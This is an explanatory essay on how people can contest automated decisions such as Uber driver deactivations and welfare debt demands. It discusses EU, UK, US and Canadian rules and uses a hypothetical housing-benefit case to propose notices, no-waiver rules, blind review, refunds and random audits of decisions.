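The Platform Work Directive suits Uber's drivers better. It requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close an account, and it protects the people who oversee the systems from being fired or disciplined for doing their job. That protection addresses the fear that kept Polish clerks from rejecting their software's profiles. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law and were still doing so in August, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

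California's rule doesn't depend on automation, so a driver doesn't need to know whether software made the decision. Wallace (2026) reports in *USA* that Rideshare Drivers United, which represents roughly 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it was ignoring the requirement to provide an appeals process. The group says that drivers lose access without knowing why and have no way to challenge it. Uber says in its published principles that drivers should have a clear explanation and "feel they have a voice".

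Canada's directive applies to federal departments, so it would not help an Uber driver. It covers systems that assist human decision-makers as well as those that replace them, so a department must still follow it when an official signs the letter. For decisions with the greatest potential impact, it requires a person to make the final decision.

### Does a human signature make a difference?

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might argue that any human step takes a decision outside it. On this reading, Uber could have one employee click "confirm" on thousands of deactivations, and drivers would lose Article 22's protection without gaining a real review.

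The literal reading would make the rule almost pointless, and the Amsterdam court rejected it when it looked at what Uber's reviewers could do. The UK's definition is even harder to reconcile with it. The reading has some basis in the text, since "solely" must exclude some decisions. Companies also need to know in advance whether their procedures are lawful, which is difficult if the answer depends on how carefully each employee worked. But they can get most of that certainty by keeping records of what reviewers saw, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software.

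IO+ expects courts and regulators to look to Uber's appeal against the 2026 fine for guidance on where the boundary lies. The appeal may not provide it, because the AP found no human involvement at all. It would do so only if Uber showed that people had taken part in some of the deactivations and the court then had to decide whether they had done enough.

A European Commission proposal from November 2025, separate from the Omnibus that changed the AI Act's dates, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that such a rule would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. The change would not by itself excuse a company that failed to tell drivers about its automated decisions.

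Article 22 also leaves a gap for drivers whose cases get a genuine review. Suppose an employee with enough time and authority reads the whole file, wrongly concludes that the driver committed fraud and closes the account. The decision is not solely automated, so the driver has no right under Article 22(3) to contest it. The driver can still ask for the data and have errors in it corrected, but the conclusion may be wrong even if the data is accurate. The Platform Work Directive closes this gap by letting platform workers request a review of such decisions even when a person made them. The platform must reply within two weeks and, if the decision infringed the worker's rights, correct it or pay compensation.

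## How to keep a challenge open after people have complied

A right to a review helps little if people lose it by complying with the decision. Subpostmasters signed accounts that the Post Office later used against them, and many Robodebt recipients had paid long before a court found the scheme unlawful. A better procedure would let people comply and still dispute the decision later.

Imagine that Ana receives housing benefit from her city. In March, software compares her file with tax records and flags €6,000 in unreported wages. An official accepts the flag, and the city demands €1,800 back. Ana never had the job, but she pays because she is afraid of losing her benefit. In November she learns that a cleaning company had filed another woman's wages under Ana's tax number.

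*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge like Ana's could fail. A person may not know why the decision was made, may have an explanation but no evidence to test it, or may have evidence but nowhere to take it. An appeal may have no clear criteria for success, or it may succeed without anyone correcting the error.

### Rights to contest and contestability by design

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the audits and impact assessments that most US proposals favour. They distinguish kinds of contestation in two ways. A law can set precise rules or broad standards, and it can emphasise procedure or also give people substantive rights. In Ana's city, the four combinations might look like this:

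| | Precise rule | Broad standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The city must answer an objection within 30 days | The city must give people a fair hearing |
| Substantive right | The city must cancel a debt based on someone else's wages | The city must cancel an unreasonable demand |

Ana can easily tell whether the city has broken a rule to answer within 30 days, but the city could answer on time and still be wrong. A broad standard covers errors that lawmakers did not foresee, although she may need a lawyer to argue that the city has breached it. Precise rules seem best for notices, deadlines and refunds, while a broad standard seems best for judging whether the decision was right.

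The legal scholar Marco Almada thinks protection should start before there is a decision to appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes his proposal for "contestability by design", in which a representative group of affected people would help design the system so that they could point out risks early. People would also get information about each decision and a way to challenge it, perhaps through the system's own interface.

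Benefit recipients might have warned Ana's city that employers sometimes misfile wages. The city could then have asked her to confirm the €6,000 before calculating a debt. This would have cost the city little. But the designers must also decide what happens when someone doesn't reply, since under Robodebt people who didn't respond could be given a debt. And because no group of advisers will foresee every error, people will still need appeals.

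Most organisations seem to think of contestability mainly as an appeal. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 public submissions on the AI ethics framework that the Australian government proposed in 2019. Most submitters envisaged the processes that already exist for human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman, tribunal or court. The submissions came largely from companies and academics, so they offer little evidence of what people in Ana's position want.

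People disagreed about whether contestability is valuable in itself or as a means to fairness and accountability. This matters because an organisation that treats contestability as part of transparency may think an explanation is enough. Many agreed that contestability protects individuals, but some objected that victims should not carry the whole burden of finding mistakes. Lyons and colleagues call it the last line of defence, and cite the AI Now Institute's finding that governments have used the existence of appeals to argue against reforming their systems.

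### Notice and reasons that people can check

Ana's first letter should tell her that software compared her records, and how she can object. The city would have to add a few sentences to the letter and would probably receive some extra objections. Many organisations don't even explain how to object. Lyons and colleagues describe Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Many of those 230 had received no information about how to appeal, or no answer when they did.

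The letter also needs to give reasons that Ana can check. If the city writes only that she failed to report €6,000, she can only deny it. If it also names the employer and the dates, she can phone the cleaning company in March instead of finding out by accident in November.

Stewart also proposes letting people change the inputs to a system to see whether the result changes, without seeing how the model works. A rejected job applicant could use this to test whether her age made a difference. It would help Ana less, because the test would show that she would owe nothing without the €6,000, but not that the wages belonged to someone else. Repeated tests could also teach people how to cheat the system, so Stewart proposes that licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk areas.

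Stewart's evidence for the importance of such access comes from 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 finished cases where they had some access to evidence about the system, but in only one of the 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Stewart's classification adds to the problem by counting claimants who could make specific, testable claims as having partial access, which made those with strong cases more likely to be in the group with access.

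Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that explanations should also cover why an organisation developed and deployed the system. Ana doesn't need this to get her own money back, but if she learned that the city had never checked how often employers misfile wages, she could argue that other people's debts were probably wrong too.

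### Complying without giving up the claim

Ideally, Ana would not have to pay until someone had reviewed the demand. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which the computer scientist Steven Bellovin covers in *Contestability*, the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the state stops their benefits. American credit card law, which Kaminski and Urban use as a case study, lets a cardholder withhold payment on a disputed charge while the card company investigates.

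One objection is that people who owe the money will appeal to gain time. Suppose 400 people object to demands averaging €1,800, and each review takes six months. The city would receive €720,000 half a year late, which would cost it €14,400 at 4% annual interest. It would also lose some money permanently because people move away or go bankrupt. Charging ordinary interest on debts upheld on appeal would remove much of the advantage of delay, whereas a penalty would deter people with honest objections.

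Suspension would not have helped Ana after she had paid, so she also needs a no-waiver rule. Under this rule, a person can still challenge a decision after paying a demand, signing a form or obeying an instruction, because none of these counts as accepting it. The rule would have put Lee Castleton, whom the High Court held to his signed branch accounts, in a much stronger position.

The rule should apply automatically. If it protected only people who wrote "paid under protest" on the form, it would mainly help those who had already seen a lawyer.

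The main drawback of keeping challenges open after payment is that the city can never treat a payment as final. People also need to be able to settle a dispute for good, because the city has no reason to offer Ana a compromise if she can reopen the case a month later. An exception for settlements is reasonable if the person had independent advice and, unlike the Robodebt claimants in 2020, had seen the relevant evidence.

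A no-waiver rule works best for money, which the city can pay back. It helps much less for a patient who left a nursing facility too early or a migrant who has left the country. When compliance causes irreversible harm, suspending the decision is worth a much greater burden.

### When the time limit starts

If Ana had 90 days from the date of the demand to appeal, her time would have run out in June, five months before she discovered the mistake. Counting from the discovery would give her until February. English law already counts this way when someone sues over the consequences of a mistake. Under the Limitation Act 1980, the time limit starts only once they have discovered the mistake or could have done so with reasonable diligence.

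Such a rule makes old cases harder to decide, because officials leave and documents disappear. It also requires the city to keep the records, the output and the version of the software for longer, which is worse for privacy. A final time limit of, say, ten years would reduce these problems, with an exception for cases where the organisation hid the error.

The two sides may also argue about when Ana should have noticed. The city could avoid most of these arguments if the 90 days began only when it sent her a notice with the employer's name, the dates, the source of the record and instructions for objecting. The city would then have a reason to write good notices, because they would let it close cases sooner.

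### A review without sight of the output

When Ana objects, the city should give her case to someone who had no part in the first decision. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research showing that people consider an appeal to the original decision-maker less fair than an appeal to someone new.

A new reviewer can also be swayed by a wrong output. The radiologists who saw wrong suggestions often gave wrong ratings, and an official who opens Ana's file and first reads "recover €1,800" may be influenced in the same way. The reviewer should read the evidence and write down a provisional decision before seeing the output. Because the output may contain useful information, the reviewer can look at it afterwards and change the decision, but should record the reason for any change.

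This takes more time, and somebody has to prepare a file without the output, but it lets the city measure its reviewers' switch fraction directly. The reviewer of an appeal can guess that the first decision went against the person, because people rarely appeal against decisions in their favour. But the city can still hide the software's calculation and the first official's reasoning.

Even an independent reviewer could not help Ana if they looked only at the tax record, which lists her earnings as €6,000. She needs to be able to submit evidence from outside the disputed data, such as her bank statements and a letter from the cleaning company. South Africa's grant appeals lack this safeguard. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives an American example in which software assessed how much home care people needed. One question asked whether the person had any foot problems, and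 an assessor answered no because the person's feet had been amputated. A reviewer who only reread the form would have found no error.

Outside evidence is slower to check than a database, and some people will forge it. The city can reduce the risk of forgery by contacting the bank or employer directly. It should probably do this anyway, since a company is more likely to answer the city than to answer a stranger who says its payroll is wrong.

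Finally, the reviewer must be able to cancel the debt. If the reviewer can only advise a manager, someone who has not read Ana's evidence will decide her appeal. This power may produce inconsistent results, which the city can limit by publishing its criteria and anonymised past decisions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also recommends published timelines and remedies that correct the underlying rules as well as the individual result.

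### Refunds, corrected records and similar cases

If Ana wins, the city should return the €1,800 with interest and pay for losses she can document, such as overdraft fees. It must also deal with the false record, or the software will flag the same wages again. The city can't change the tax office's data itself, but it can report the error, mark Ana's file and tell anyone it gave the false information to. Stewart gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but does not update the record.

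The city should then look for other people with the same problem. If the cleaning company misfiled one worker's wages, it may have misfiled other workers' wages too. The city can search for every demand that relied on the company's data. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that one challenge can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. The city's payment records would let it send refunds to people who had never appealed, as Australia did after Robodebt.

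### Checking the decisions that nobody appealed

If the city searches for cases like Ana's, it will find only errors that somebody has already discovered. It has to check a random sample of decisions to learn how many others there are.

Suppose the city makes 2,000 demands a year, of which people appeal 40 and reviewers reverse 25. From these figures alone, the number of wrong demands could be anywhere from 25 to 1,985. The city therefore gives a random 200 of the 2,000 files to reviewers who don't know what the software produced or what the first official decided. They find that 30 of the 200 demands, or 15%, were wrong.

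If 15% of all 2,000 demands were wrong, as in the sample, the total is about 300. The standard error of the 15% is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 20%, or roughly 200 to 400 wrong demands. The appeals corrected 25 of the estimated 300, or about one in twelve.

If the reviewers received only files that had led to a demand, they would know the original decision in every case. The city must therefore mix in files where it demanded nothing, perhaps another 200. At half an hour per file, the 400 files would take 200 hours, or a little over five weeks of one official's time. The extra files would also show how often the city misses overpayments.

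The estimate assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they miss 20% of the wrong demands and mistakenly object to 5% of the correct ones, finding 30 errors in 200 files implies about 267 wrong demands in total. If they instead object to 10% of the correct ones, the same finding implies about 143. The city could guard against this by having two people decide each file separately and a third settle their disagreements, although this would at least double the cost.

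After the appeals and the random check, roughly 245 people would still have paid money they didn't owe. The city can find many of them by looking at what caused the 30 errors. If 18 came from misfiled wages, about 180 of the 2,000 demands probably have the same fault, and the city can contact employers about similar records. If the 30 errors have nothing in common, it may have to re-examine all the demands or stop using the software.

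### What experiments on appeals have found

Experiments suggest that people value the right to appeal, but provide much less evidence on whether appeals correct mistakes. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional loan applicant it had rejected. Some participants read that Kim could not contest the decision. Others read that Kim could submit new information for the same system to reconsider, or ask a new human reviewer to decide again using the original information.

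Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and the difference between them was not significant. Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's voice in the process at an average of −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with new information and −0.65 with a new reviewer. Even with an appeal, they evidently thought Kim had little say. Ana needs an appeal that combines new evidence with a new reviewer, which neither version did.

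Other results are mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite a study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness. *Fair and Responsible AI* cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which people dividing tasks within a group thought the outcome was fairer when they could correct or appeal it.

A larger experiment tested whether people want appeals because appeals correct errors. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers chose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed in features such as who made the decision, whether applicants could appeal to a human, and how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

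Adding an appeal made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, compared with 6.8 points for an independent bias audit. Involving a human in the original decision added 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed when errors were three times as common, which suggests they wanted appeals for more than correcting errors.

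Wang and colleagues think people may partly value appeals as a sign of respect, though participants may also have doubted that appeals work well in a system that makes many mistakes. The choices were hypothetical, the appeals cost nothing, and participants weren't told how well the appeals worked. The result is still a warning that a company could make its system more attractive by offering an appeal that rarely corrects anything. Satisfaction surveys would probably miss this, but deciding a random sample of cases again would reveal it.

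There is some evidence that review changes decisions, including those that nobody challenges. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines professional tennis, where the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system can overturn an official's call. Officials made different initial calls when their calls could be reviewed, and the paper argues that even accurate review can replace one type of error with another. In Ana's city, officials who dislike being overruled might stop making doubtful demands. Some people would then escape false debts and others would keep money they owed, but neither effect would appear in the appeal figures.

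### Reviewers who are less accurate than the system

Human reviewers can make good decisions worse. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sele and Chugunova in which human intervention reduced a system's accuracy. Whether this counts against appeals depends on which cases reviewers see.

Suppose the city's appeal reviewers, who have less time than the team doing the random check, judge 80% of cases correctly. Of the city's 2,000 original demands, 1,700 were right and 300 were wrong. If the appeal reviewers re-decided all 2,000, they would correct 240 wrong demands but cancel 340 that were right.

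The 40 appeals are different, because people who know that a debt is false have more reason to object. If 28 of the 40 demands were wrong, the same reviewers would cancel about 22 of those and two or three of the 12 that were right, so most of their roughly 25 reversals would be correct. Reviewers who are right with probability *x* reduce the number of errors if more than 1 − *x* of the decisions they review are wrong. Here *x* is 80%, so the threshold is 20%.

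Counting errors this way gives a wrongly cancelled debt the same weight as a wrongly enforced one. Losing €1,800 is usually much worse for someone on housing benefit than for a city, so appeals may be worthwhile even below the threshold.

### People who don't appeal

Appeals may mainly help people with time, education and money. The random check can show whether this is happening. Suppose the city divides the 2,000 people into better-off and poorer halves, and 100 of the 200 randomly chosen files come from each.

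| | Better-off half | Poorer half |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong demands among the 100 checked | 12 | 18 |
| Estimated wrong demands in total | 120 | 180 |
| Demands reversed on appeal | 19 | 6 |
| Share of wrong demands that appeals corrected | about 1 in 6 | 1 in 30 |

Appeals clearly correct far fewer of the city's mistakes about poorer people, though the samples are too small to show that the city makes more mistakes about them.

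The city could help more people use appeals. Abolishing them would only take away the 25 corrections. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), people affected by algorithmic decisions asked for help understanding and contesting them, and for clarity about who was responsible. Some of the Australian submissions proposed class actions and challenges brought by other groups on someone's behalf.

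Advisers cost money, and some people will not appeal even with help. Large organisations can also pay for reviews more easily than small ones, as the software company Adobe pointed out in its submission. Random checks and searches for similar cases therefore especially help people who never object, because the city can find errors in their cases and send refunds without waiting for them to ask.
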